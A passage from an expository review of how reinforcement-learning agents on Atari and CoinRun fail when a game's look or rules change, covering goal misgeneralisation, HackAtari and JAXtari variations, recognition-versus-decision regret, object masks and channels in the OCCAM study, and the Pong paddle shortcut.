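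Another difficulty is that a new look usually changes several things at once. A new art style for a platform game may alter the background, the lighting and the characters together, and an experimenter cannot tell from the drop in score which of them mattered. *KAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for visual generalisation, varies one known aspect of appearance, or axis, at a time, so an experimenter can identify which kinds of change an agent tolerates and which make it fail. This helps predict what a mask could do, because a mask that blanks the background should help with failures on the background axis but not with failures caused by the look of the objects themselves. However, varying one axis at a time can miss failures that appear only when two aspects change together.

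### Breaking a correlation built into training

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on many levels and test it on new ones. In the standard game the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that learns to reach the right-hand end earns the same reward as one that learns to collect the coin, no matter how many levels they train on.

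In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level at test time. Their agents still cleared the obstacles skilfully and headed for the end, often leaving the coin behind. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

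This is more informative than a drop in score. An agent confused by the new levels would stumble or fall into pits, so one that runs competently to the wrong place has shown what it learned, or at least that it didn't learn to seek the coin. It is unclear which visible feature the agent follows, if any, because always moving right requires no landmark. The experiment also doesn't show how often such errors arise in ordinary games, since here the correlation was perfect and known beforehand. The experimenter has to suspect a particular confusion before testing for it.

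### HackAtari: making the game easier

Blüml and colleagues focused their tests on changes that should make a game easier. The HackAtari collection contains more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, made by overwriting the console's memory. This method takes almost no extra computing time, but it can change only what the game stores there.

The tests of pixel agents used 32 variations of 17 games. The agents came from six algorithms: DQN, its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which trains a more complex network on experience from many copies of a game at once. Each agent had trained on the original game for 200 million frames and received no further training. The reported figures are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results.

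To check whether the changes made the games easier for people, Blüml and colleagues also ran an online study through Prolific, a service that recruits paid research participants. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. Participants earned £7, plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores. Of the 160 people who completed the study, 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who stopped playing, missed a phase or had technical trouble. The paper also mentions 134 participants at one point, without explanation, but the final results use 128, or eight or nine people for each of 15 games.

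People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell from 269 to 242 in BankHeist, where the new version replaced two banks with police cars that chase the player, and from 997 to 674 in MsPacman, where the maze had a new layout. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the MsPacman players were tired or had learned safe routes that no longer worked.

The table gives average scores before and after the change in ten of the games.

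| Game | Change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | player turns red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| SpaceInvaders | shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Freeway | all cars stop | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | ice floes line up and stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
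| Kangaroo | monkeys and coconuts disappear | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest | enemies disappear | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| MsPacman | new maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Asterix | player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bowling | only two pins in play | 110 → 192 | 34 → 41 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |

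The colour changes are the most striking because they leave the task unchanged. All six algorithms played Boxing well, scoring between 77 and 99, but fell slightly below zero when their boxer turned red. In Riverraid, a new set of colours cut PPO's score from 16,186 to 368, far below the score of about 1,476 from random play in the recoloured game. The effect was milder in Freeway, where black cars lowered PPO's score from 31 to 25 and DQN's from 27 to 10.

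Small shifts in position could be just as damaging. Moving the shields in SpaceInvaders by one pixel, which players often fail to notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314 but left PPO's about the same. Some changes helped the agents. In StarGunner, a shooting game, freezing the flying enemies in place raised IMPALA's score from 166,881 to 878,106.

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues measured how far each agent stayed ahead of random play:

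performance change = [(changed score − random score in changed game) − (original score − random score in original game)] / |original score − random score in original game|

A value of 0 means the agent kept its whole lead over random play, and −1 means it lost the lead entirely. For PPO in Boxing, random play scores 1.5 in the original and about 1.1 in the red version, so PPO's lead falls from 97.5 to −2.1, a performance change of −1.02. Subtracting the random score is better than using a simple ratio because some changes make it easier for everyone to score points. In Asterix, for example, random play earns about 219 points in the original and 2,063 when the player is Obelix, so part of the large rise in people's scores comes from more generous scoring.

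By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally did worse. One of the 10, Bowling, is doubtful. IMPALA's raw score went up in that game, but the score for random play also rose, from 63 to 90 by the researchers' own measurement, and IMPALA was below random play in both versions. The loss of more than half is arithmetically correct, but it is weak evidence of lost skill because the agent never played better than chance. Nine clear cases out of 15 is still a poor record for the most robust pixel agent in the comparison. Even so, IMPALA's average across all the variations stayed above the level of a human expert, because it started far ahead in some games and gained in others.

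### Does failing an easier game reveal a shortcut?

The human study is meant to rule out the possibility that the changed games are simply harder. If people who learned the same original game do at least as well in the new version, difficulty in the ordinary sense can't explain an agent's drop in score. Earlier tests that made games more complicated couldn't rule out this explanation, because people would have struggled too.

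The argument is reasonable, but the human evidence has weaknesses. Everyone played the changed version last, after up to half an hour of practice, and no comparison group played the original in that final phase, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed version, while the agents could not. The information page for Freeway even stated that all the cars had stopped, although the consent form described the changes as unknown and players later had to identify them.

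The players were also beginners. In Boxing they averaged −3 before the change and −1 after it, about the same as random play, so they had no skill to lose. This limitation matters more for changes to the game's logic than for colour changes, which visibly leave the rules the same. We don't need a human study to know that a red boxer is no harder to control than a white one.

What counts as "easier" depends on what the player already knows. As with the road full of parked cars, an agent may fail because its experience is narrow rather than because it relies on a spurious cue.

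HackAtari includes a second version of Freeway with stationary cars, which, judging by its name, parks them at the edge of the road. Both versions should be trivial. PPO scored 39 in the edge version, better than its 31 in the original game, but only 8 in the other. M-DQN scored 40 in one and almost nothing in the other. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern to PPO, with 11 in the edge version and 35 in the other. If all these agents had learned the same shortcut based on moving traffic, it should have failed in both versions. The results fit better with networks that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar arrangements and happen to respond well to some.

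In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys also earns points. Blüml and colleagues note that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. Without the monkeys, the agent loses those points, and it has never learned to climb. Hitting the monkeys did produce reward, so they were not a spurious cue. The agent found a way to score that its designers hadn't intended. The same may be true in Seaquest, where removing the enemies takes away the points for shooting them.

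An agent that relies on a shortcut should go wrong in the direction its cue points, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin, whereas an agent with a gap in its experience might do anything. A final score can't distinguish the two, so the HackAtari results are strong evidence of brittleness but weaker evidence about its cause. The cause matters for masking because a mask can remove a misleading cue, such as a shade of grey, but can't give an agent practice in a skill it lacks, such as climbing ladders.

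### Editing one assumption at a time

More precise changes to a game can help narrow down the cause. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites 45 Atari games in JAX, a programming framework that can run thousands of copies of a game on one graphics processor. Because the source code is available, researchers can change a single rule, picture or reward and leave the rest unchanged.

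In Kangaroo, HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing, but it can't move the ladders because the console's memory does not store their positions. JAXtari can make both changes and can also deduct points for punching. If an agent copes without monkeys but gets lost when the ladders move, it has probably memorised a route. If it stays on the ground floor when there are no monkeys, it has probably learned to fight rather than climb. Deducting points for punching can't change how an already trained agent behaves, but it makes the punching show up in the score.

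Delfosse and colleagues trained pixel-based PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on the modified versions without further training. Performance fell under most of the modifications, including simplifications, and rarely improved. In several games, it fell even when only the objects' images were swapped and the gameplay stayed the same. These results broadly confirm the HackAtari findings with new agents and a wider range of changes. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share several researchers and use the same measure of performance change.

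The new games also run fast enough for a pixel agent to complete 100 million training steps in under an hour on one processor. A researcher who suspects a shortcut can therefore train an agent, test it and try a variation in a single working session. For example, the researcher could train some agents with parked cars on a few roads and see whether a little experience removes the failure. If it did, narrow experience would be the better explanation.

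Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that even precise modifications can be hard to compare with the original game, because some change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately, and separating simplifications from harder versions. The rewritten games are also not exact copies. The team checked them by using language models to compare the code with the original manuals and by having people play old and new versions side by side, but small differences in timing and collisions may remain. Delfosse and colleagues do not expect an agent trained on one version to transfer directly to the other, because such small differences can be enough to disrupt its play, which suggests that pixel agents are brittle.

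### Recognition errors and decision errors

All these tests measure only whether the agent as a whole passes or fails. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two parts of the network, either of which may cause the failure: the convolutional layers, which turn the image into a short list of features (recognition), and the later layers, which turn those features into an action (decision).

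Regret is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets. Hüyük and colleagues split it in two:

recognition regret = best possible return − best return achievable with the agent's features

decision regret = best return achievable with the agent's features − the agent's actual return

Total regret is the sum of recognition regret and decision regret. Recognition regret is high when the features have lost essential information, which no later layer can recover. Decision regret is high when the features contain everything necessary but the later layers use them badly.

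To separate decision regret from recognition regret after a change of environment, the researchers compare three agents in the test environment. The first is the original agent, with no further training. The second keeps the original recognition layers but has decision layers trained in the test environment. The third was trained entirely in the test environment. The second agent's improvement over the first estimates decision regret, and the third agent's improvement over the second estimates recognition regret.

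The method was tested on agents with known faults, in mazes and in Pong. Forcing an agent to act randomly some of the time damages its decisions but not its features, and almost all of the resulting regret was decision regret. Blanking random pixels damages what the agent can recognise, and the resulting regret was mainly recognition regret.

The main maze experiment deliberately includes a spurious cue. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. The door can be at the north end, the centre or the south end of a wall. During training, the colour of the key and door depends on the door's position, so an agent can learn where to go from either the position or the colour. In the test, the key and door are always grey.

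Hüyük and colleagues trained three kinds of agent that differed only in what they could see. All three did well in training. The table shows their regret in the test, where 1 is the maximum.

| What the agent sees | Total regret | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Everything except colour | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Everything except the door | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |

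The agent with the full image failed almost completely, but most of the loss came from its decision layers. Its features still encoded the door's position, but they also encoded its colour. A grey door in a familiar place therefore produced an unfamiliar combination, which the decision layers did not treat as the same situation. Hüyük and colleagues call such features over-specific. The agent that could not see the door had under-specific features, which captured the colour and little else of use. Retraining its decision layers recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Individual runs varied a great deal, so the split between feature and decision losses is less certain than the totals.

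This result shows that an agent can fail because of an irrelevant feature even when it also extracts the relevant one. In such a case, a saliency map would probably highlight the door, and the agent would appear to be working correctly. The remedy also depends on the type of failure, because retraining the last layers may repair most of the damage when features are over-specific, but when they are under-specific the network has to relearn how to extract features from the image.

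The method is limited as a diagnostic tool because it requires training new agents in the changed environment, which is easy in a maze but hard on a robot. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the line between recognition and decision, because a deep network has no natural boundary between them.

The two restricted agents were, in effect, trained on masked inputs. Hiding the colour, which was the spurious cue, solved the problem completely without reducing performance in training. The other mask hid the door, which was the causal cue, but left the colour visible, and that agent did nearly as badly in the test as the one with no mask.

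## Masked inputs in Atari: what happens when the look of the game changes

Hüyük and colleagues knew which feature of their maze was misleading and could hide that feature alone. Nobody knows this about an Atari game, so researchers who mask these games follow a general rule of keeping the objects and treating the rest of the screen as unnecessary.

Earlier work added object information to the image without removing anything. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed running an object recogniser on each screen and stacking its results on top of the normal colour image. With k detected objects, a three-channel colour image becomes an input with 3 + k channels, and the network can use any of them.

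Davidson and Lake's *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested object channels on Frostbite, a game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. Hand-written rules sorted the pixels by colour and position to produce one channel for each kind of object. The agent was Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. With these channels, it needed fewer than 10 million training steps to pass the score that Rainbow's developers had reported after 200 million. Davidson and Lake also removed individual channels to see which objects mattered, and tested agents in unfamiliar game situations, where the channels tended to help.

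Those results come from a single game. They also don't show how the agent would perform if the game's colours changed, which could cause rules that find objects by colour to fail.

### The OCCAM experiment

The OCCAM study examined that question in 12 games. Blüml and colleagues trained separate PPO agents on each of the six inputs described earlier, from pixels to object lists, and then tested them in altered versions of the games with no further training. Each agent trained for 40 million frames, a fifth as many as the pixel agents in the HackAtari tests.

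Three agents were trained for each combination of game and input, each from a different random seed. Each agent played ten episodes of every version of the game, and the scores below are interquartile means over the 30 episodes for each version. Because those episodes come from only three training runs, they are much better evidence of how well these agents play than of how another training run would turn out.

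During training, the emulator replaced the agent's chosen action with its previous one a quarter of the time. This standard precaution, known as sticky actions, makes it harder for an agent to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. Blüml and colleagues turned sticky actions off for their main tests so that random noise would not obscure the effect of altering the games, then repeated all the tests with them on.

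### Scores in the original games

Robustness matters little if the masked agent plays the unaltered games badly. The table gives the scores in those games, with a dash where the study reports none.

| Game | Pixels | Object mask | Binary mask | Class mask | Object channels | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 565 | 491 | 520 | 449 | 526 | 199 |
| BankHeist | 1,177 | 876 | 1,330 | 1,300 | 1,274 | – |
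| Bowling | 67 | 66 | 63 | 69 | 63 | 62 |
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Breakout | 290 | 324 | 360 | 271 | 380 | 49 |
| Freeway | 32 | 33 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 30 |
| Frostbite | 47 | 47 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 63 |
| MsPacman | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 | 1,697 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 | 8,160 | 7,954 | 3,934 |
| Skiing | −3,204 | −3,235 | −3,264 | −3,201 | −3,206 | – |
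| SpaceInvaders | 543 | 906 | 912 | 802 | 988 | 378 |

Masking an image did little harm to the agents' scores and sometimes raised them a great deal. In MsPacman, the agent with object channels scored more than twice as much as the pixel agent, and in SpaceInvaders, agents using any of the four masks outscored it by at least 47%. The losses were smaller, at about a quarter of the pixel agent's score with the object mask in BankHeist and about a fifth with the class mask in Amidar. The agent given the object list did much worse than the pixel agent in five games, which Blüml and colleagues attribute to the loss of spatial layout.

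Some of the gains may come more from faster learning than from greater skill. In the HackAtari tests, a pixel-based PPO agent trained on 200 million frames averaged 7,225 in MsPacman, almost exactly what the channel agent reached here with 40 million. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different settings. For the same number of frames, the channel agents took six to ten hours to train, while agents using pixels or single-image masks took two to four. Blüml and colleagues say that masking reduces the experience an agent needs, but they report scores at only one length of training.

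Object channels greatly improved Rainbow's performance on Frostbite in the earlier result, but surprisingly they did not help PPO. Without sticky actions, PPO scored 47 with pixels and 49 with channels. With sticky actions, it scored 296 and 278. The cause of the difference between Rainbow and PPO is uncertain, because the two algorithms learn in different ways and the two teams built their channels differently, but a benefit found with one algorithm need not carry over to another. PPO's scores were about six times higher with sticky actions, apparently because the agents had trained with them and got stuck when the game became fully predictable.

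In Skiing, the normal reward is so sparse that Blüml and colleagues used it only for testing and trained the agents on a substitute. The substitute penalised any departure from one fixed heading, rewarded speed and gave a large bonus whenever the game's score changed. Agents using the five image inputs scored within 2% of one another, although three of the masks hide which way the skier is facing. Blüml and colleagues infer that the agents got the direction from successive frames. The substitute reward may also have helped, because an agent that mostly holds one heading has less use for that information.

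### New colours and new drawings

Nine of the altered games change only how things look. In Amidar, the player walks along a grid while avoiding enemies, and the alterations turn the enemies into pigs or the player into a paint roller. The Boxing change makes the player red and the opponent blue, according to HackAtari's *Modifications*, the list of available changes. Neither boxer has either colour in the original, so the change does not swap their colours, although it is sometimes taken for a swap. Riverraid has three alternative colour sets.

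| Change | Pixels | Object mask | Binary mask | Class mask | Object channels | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: enemies become pigs | 565 → 555 | 491 → 352 | 520 → 531 | 449 → 526 | 526 → 108 | 199 → 322 |
| Amidar: player becomes a paint roller | 565 → 150 | 491 → 323 | 520 → 541 | 449 → 439 | 526 → 527 | 199 → 202 |
| Boxing: red player, blue opponent | 96 → −2 | 97 → 77 | 99 → 96 | 97 → 97 | 99 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
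| Breakout: all bricks red | 290 → 306 | 324 → 315 | 360 → 347 | 271 → 279 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 290 → 52 | 324 → 171 | 360 → 349 | 271 → 289 | 380 → 374 | 49 → 47 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 32 → 23 | 33 → 22 | 33 → 33 | 32 → 33 | 33 → 33 | 30 → 30 |
| Riverraid: colour set 2 | 7,849 → 393 | 7,939 → 7,674 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 8,160 → 8,164 | 7,954 → 7,995 | 3,934 → 3,583 |
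| Riverraid: colour set 3 | 7,849 → 453 | 7,939 → 7,688 | 8,077 → 8,226 | 8,160 → 8,094 | 7,954 → 8,061 | 3,934 → 3,814 |
| Riverraid: colour set 4 | 7,849 → 5,759 | 7,939 → 7,435 | 8,077 → 8,199 | 8,160 → 8,066 | 7,954 → 7,961 | 3,934 → 3,633 |

The agent using the binary mask kept between 96% and 104% of its original score in all nine cases. The pixel agent lost about 95% of its score in two of the Riverraid colour sets and all of it in Boxing, but its score barely changed with the pigs or the red bricks.

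Object masks fell in between. Their column is the most informative because these masks remove the background but keep the objects' shades. Object-mask agents kept a larger share of their score than pixel agents in six of the nine cases and a smaller share in three. In Freeway, the clearest failure, removing the road did not help the object-mask agent, which had trouble with the cars' shades. Its score dropped from 33 to 22 when the cars turned black, no better than the pixel agent's drop from 32 to 23.

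In Riverraid, by contrast, the agent with the object mask lost only 3% to 6%, which suggests that the pixel agent's collapse was due more to changes in the river and its banks than to changes in the planes and ships. This interpretation depends on which parts of the image the colour sets change. Blüml and colleagues describe them as changes to all the objects, while HackAtari has separate commands for recolouring only the objects and for recolouring everything. Running the same agents under both commands would show how much of the loss comes from recolouring the background.

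The size of the object mask's benefit in Boxing is also uncertain. In *Balancing Abstraction and Spatial Relationships for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier and shorter paper from the same project, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues reported that object-mask agents' scores fell from 93 to 45 (standard deviation 26) with the new colours. The later figures are 97 and 77. The earlier paper used ordinary averages, which a few bad games lower more than they lower an interquartile mean. In both papers, the object mask did far better than pixels and far worse than the binary mask.

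The main experiments switched off sticky actions, but the patterns also hold with them on. In Boxing, the pixel agent's score still fell from 93 to 9 with the new colours, while the binary-mask agent's stayed at 96. In Amidar, the channel agent's score still fell from 527 to 108 with the pigs.

### Stability that the input guarantees

A binary mask records only where the boxes are, so if the extractor finds the same boxes after recolouring, the agent's input is unchanged. The agent then chooses its actions as before, and because the game's rules are also unchanged, its expected score is the same. The observed range of 96% to 104% is then variation between batches of games. Blüml and colleagues treat the stable scores as confirmation that agents can generalise across surface differences by focusing on underlying information such as position, but for binary masks the test cannot show this.

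This argument holds whatever the agent has learned, even if its weights are random or it relies on a terrible shortcut based on the positions of the boxes. Binary masks already prevent the agent from seeing colour, so a stable score after recolouring is no evidence that it follows a better rule than a pixel agent does.

The guarantee is useful to anyone who only needs an agent that ignores colour, because it covers every colour scheme, not just the ones tested. The empirical finding is that an agent can score 360 in the original Breakout and 4,833 in the original MsPacman from plain white boxes, which was not obvious in advance.

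In Boxing, an agent that ignores colour can still learn a poor rule. A binary mask turns the two boxers into unlabelled boxes, so the agent must use something other than colour to work out which one it controls. It could use how each box responds to its actions, or just learn which part of the ring it usually occupies. The short paper includes a relevant test, omitted from the later paper, in which the player starts in the lower right corner. The average score of the binary-mask agents fell from 93 to 41, with a standard deviation of 58, so some games went well and others very badly. Pixel agents fell from 91 to 57 and object-mask agents from 93 to −6. Even the object-list agents fell, from 86 to 36, although their input has a fixed place for each boxer. All four kinds of agent seem to have learned something about where they normally stand, and none of the masks prevents that.

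In SpaceInvaders, a much smaller change of position, moving the shields three pixels to the right, cut the class-mask agent's score from 802 to 318 and the object-mask agent's from 906 to 484. The pixel agent's score rose slightly, from 543 to 579. A class mask contains almost nothing but object positions, so the agent's input reflects the full shift. The channel agent's score more than doubled, from 988 to 2,171, when the shields moved by one pixel, but was only 798 when they moved by three. Blüml and colleagues do not explain the jump, which suggests that not every change in these scores is a sign of understanding or a lack of it.

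### Boxes from memory or from the image

The guarantee holds only if recolouring doesn't change the extractor's boxes. OCAtari, by Delfosse and colleagues, can find objects by reading the game's memory or by searching for colours, so it matters which method produced the boxes. A colour search could miss a repainted car, and the mask would then change.

Blüml and colleagues do not state in the OCCAM paper whether they located objects from the console's memory or from the screen, and their short paper mentions both as possibilities. The software suggests they used memory. OCAtari's source code extracts objects from memory unless the user chooses another mode. In memory mode, the object finder receives the console's 128 bytes of memory and not the screen. The package's ready-made object list works only in this mode. The usage example for the study's own code, reproduced in the *ocatariwrappers*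 entry of Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, applies a binary mask to a game without choosing a mode, so it uses the memory default. The standard example in HackAtari's documentation explicitly selects memory.

The scores also make it very likely that the extractor read the boxes from the game's memory, although only the experimenters could confirm it. If it had searched for known colours, the binary-mask agents should have lost their boxes and much of their score in at least some of the nine repainted or redrawn games, but this happened in none of them.

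HackAtari changes colours by overwriting cells in the game's memory other than those that hold the objects' positions. In effect, the masked agents had a perfect object detector that colour changes could not affect.

Even with this detector, the channel agents lost 80% of their score when Amidar's enemies were redrawn as pigs, while the pixel agents lost 2% and the binary-mask agents lost nothing. Blüml and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the extractor may have labelled the pigs as a different kind of object from the original enemies. That would not affect binary masks, which need only each object's location, and the pigs were evidently still located. Channel inputs also separate objects by kind, so the pigs would disappear from the channel where the network learned to detect enemies and appear in one that was empty throughout training. The agent would then walk into enemies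 even though they are present in its input.

Other results fit this explanation. The paint roller left the channel agents' score unchanged, as expected if the extractor still labels the redrawn player as the player. The pigs also changed the scores of agents using class masks and object lists, which both depend on labels, although those scores went up. In OCAtari's code, each kind of object has its own fixed places in the list, so a relabelled enemy would move to different places. If the explanation is right, the label acted as a new surface feature that accompanied danger throughout training but stopped doing so when the artwork changed, much as a shade of grey might for a pixel agent. An engineer could fix this by giving pigs and the original enemies the same label, but would have to know in advance that they play the same role.

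### Missing comparisons

OCCAM compares the masks with object lists and with ordinary pixel agents trained on only one colour scheme. It does not test colour augmentation, an obvious alternative that trains the pixel agent on randomly altered colours so that no particular shade stays predictive. Blüml and colleagues dismiss augmentation in their review of earlier work because, they say, it needs extensive tuning and struggles in unfamiliar conditions.

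The test would be easy to run because HackAtari can already give Breakout's paddle and ball a new colour at the start of every game. A pixel agent could train with these changing colours, excluding red, and then be tested on the red paddle and ball that cut the ordinary agent's score from 290 to 52. If its score stayed high, masking would have no special advantage against this change beyond its guarantee, and the augmented agent would still see the rest of the screen. If its score collapsed too, the case for masks would be considerably stronger.

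Replacing pixels with a binary mask both removes the background and flattens the objects. Another gap is that the study's inputs cover only three of the four possible combinations of these two changes.

| | Objects keep their look | Objects become plain boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Background kept** | pixels | not tested |
| **Background deleted** | object mask | binary mask |

The untested input is a normal screen with a plain box painted over each object. It should be as stable as a binary mask when the cars in Freeway turn black, and it would keep walls and riverbanks visible. If it also did as well as the binary mask in Boxing and Breakout, removing the background would have contributed nothing in those two games. The agent would still see a recoloured background, so the two inputs might perform differently in Riverraid.

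A further control would blank out random patches with the same total area as the deleted background. Masks remove most of the image, and a network might learn differently with fewer active pixels, regardless of which pixels remain. Agents trained with random patches would play worse, since the patches would sometimes hide the ball, but the share of their score they kept after a colour change could be compared with the share kept by agents with object masks. Without this control, the doubled score in MsPacman could come from the information about object locations or merely from the smaller number of active pixels.

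### What deletion costs

Blüml and colleagues conclude from the original games that removing the maze in MsPacman, the river in Riverraid or the skier's orientation does not hurt performance. This conclusion is sound for games that never vary, but it no longer holds when the removed part changes.

Straightening the river in Riverraid lowered the masked agents' scores by nearly two thirds and the pixel agent's by 15%. The straight river is not harder in itself, since a DQN agent trained on pixels scored 13,066 points there, against 8,987 on the normal river. With sticky actions on, the pixel-based PPO agent did no worse on the straight river either (7,888 before, 8,104 after), while the masked agents stayed below 3,000.

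HackAtari's list of changes helps explain why the masked agents did so badly. The river becomes straight, but objects still appear at their normal positions, even where the plane can no longer reach them. A masked agent therefore receives nearly the same input as on the normal river. It presumably follows the bends it has memorised and flies into banks it cannot see. The masked agents' scores are close together, between 2,705 and 2,932, which would be consistent with most of them crashing at about the same point, though the study does not report where they crashed.

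The agent fails here for the same reason it succeeds with new colours, which is that the mask hides what changed. Hiding a change of colour is harmless because the rules stay the same, but straightening the river changes where the plane can fly, so the agent needs to see it. The mask also creates a shortcut that the pixel agent did not need. Without the banks, the best available guide to the river's course is the pattern of approaching enemies, which is a spurious cue because the enemies do not determine where the banks are.

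MsPacman gives a less clear result. Blüml and colleagues tested the agents in three later mazes that none of them had reached in training.

| Maze | Pixels | Object mask | Binary mask | Class mask | Object channels | Object list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 | 4,549 | 7,188 | 1,697 |
| Second | 168 | 435 | 426 | 384 | 264 | 73 |
| Third | 561 | 310 | 331 | 419 | 120 | 109 |
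| Fourth | 101 | 254 | 664 | 491 | 138 | 99 |

Agents failed with every type of input. The best result was the binary mask's 664 in the fourth maze, less than a seventh of what the same agents scored in the original maze. The channel agents, by far the strongest in the original maze, never reached 4% of their score there.

The deleted walls don't explain this, since the pixel agents could see the walls and did no better overall. They had trained in a single maze and never had to learn that a wall blocks the way wherever it stands. An agent can memorise the corridors of one maze whether or not it can see the walls. Deleting a feature does serious harm when the pixel agent had learned to use it in a general way, as in Riverraid, but no extra harm when the agent had not, as in MsPacman. An engineer can't tell from the score in the original game which case applies, so deleting the background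 on the strength of that score carries a risk of unknown size.

BankHeist, another maze game, shows that variety during play can remove the problem. The player drives through a series of cities, which the altered version picks at random instead of in a fixed order. With all five image inputs, the agents' scores stayed within 3% of the originals. The agents had probably met many of these cities during training, so only the order was new. If the mask does hide the streets, something else in the masked image, perhaps the positions of the banks and police cars, must also have been enough to tell the cities apart.

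### Channels together with pixels

Deleting the background is risky and keeping the pixels lets colours back in, so another option is to give an agent both masked inputs and raw pixels. *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, examines this option. It is the successor to the OCCAM paper, by the same six researchers, and focuses on object channels, the input that had performed best overall in 2025, rather than masks in general. The researchers again tested agents in altered Atari games without further training. Channels substantially improved robustness to the changes, while scores in the original games remained competitive with those of pixel agents. Agents that received both channels and raw pixels were more robust than agents with pixels alone and needed less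 experience to learn.

The emphasis has shifted since 2025. The earlier paper presented masking as a replacement for pixels and argued that object information alone is enough to play well. The later paper studies the trade-off between abstraction and fidelity, and presents channels as a way to combine pixel-based and object-based learning. This returns to the 2018 approach, in which the channels supplemented the image.

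The result for combined inputs is more informative about learning than the stability of binary masks. A combined agent still receives the screen and could have kept relying on shades of grey, so its score might not stay stable when the game is repainted. If it keeps more of its score than a pixel agent does, then having the mask channels must have changed what it learned to use. A possible reason, based on the theory of Hermann and colleagues, is that a clean channel with one box in it is a highly available feature, and a network that can read an object's position so easily has less use for its shade.

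The improvement is relative to agents with pixels alone, however, and a combined agent may be less robust than one that receives only channels. Adding pixels lets the agent see the background but removes the guarantee that new colours won't affect it. Two of the 2025 tests would show whether this trade-off is worthwhile. On the straightened river, where the banks caused every masked agent to fail, a combined agent could see the banks, but it would have to have learned to use them even though the approaching enemies already predicted the river's course during training. With the pigs in Amidar, which barely affected the pixel agent, a combined agent could fall back on the image, unless it had come to rely so completely on the enemy channel that it no longer used the image to find enemies.

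## When the misleading cue is itself an object: Pong and other changes of behaviour

In Pong, every masked input keeps the opponent's paddle, so a masked agent can still use the paddle to judge the ball's height. Two altered versions of the game provide most of the evidence on whether masked agents do this less than pixel agents.

### How the shortcut came to light

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered the Pong shortcut by building agents whose decisions a person can read. These agents, called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), receive a list of objects and their properties from OCAtari. A fixed set of functions computes relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns with PPO to choose actions from these numbers, and the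 researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on single numbers.

For any moment in a game, a reader can follow the path through the tree to see which values determined the action. In Skiing, one path led to a right turn because the skier was more than 15 pixels from the left flag, a sensible reason. In Pong, the path depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

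To find out why, the researchers recorded 100,000 frames of random play and compared the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle at every tenth frame. The correlation was 0.996, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. An agent that stays level with the opponent is therefore almost always level with the ball, apart from a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a steadier guide. This is a plausible reason for a pixel agent to prefer the paddle, but it is less convincing for SCoBots, because OCAtari took their object positions from the console's memory, which screen flicker should not affect.

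One path through a tree describes only one situation, so the researchers tested the idea in Hidden Enemy, which they call NoEnemy, and in Lazy Enemy. To create Lazy Enemy, HackAtari reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, overwrites the opponent's height with its previous value. The opponent's paddle therefore stays at the height from which the ball set off, which is the wrong place for the agent to wait unless the shot was flat.

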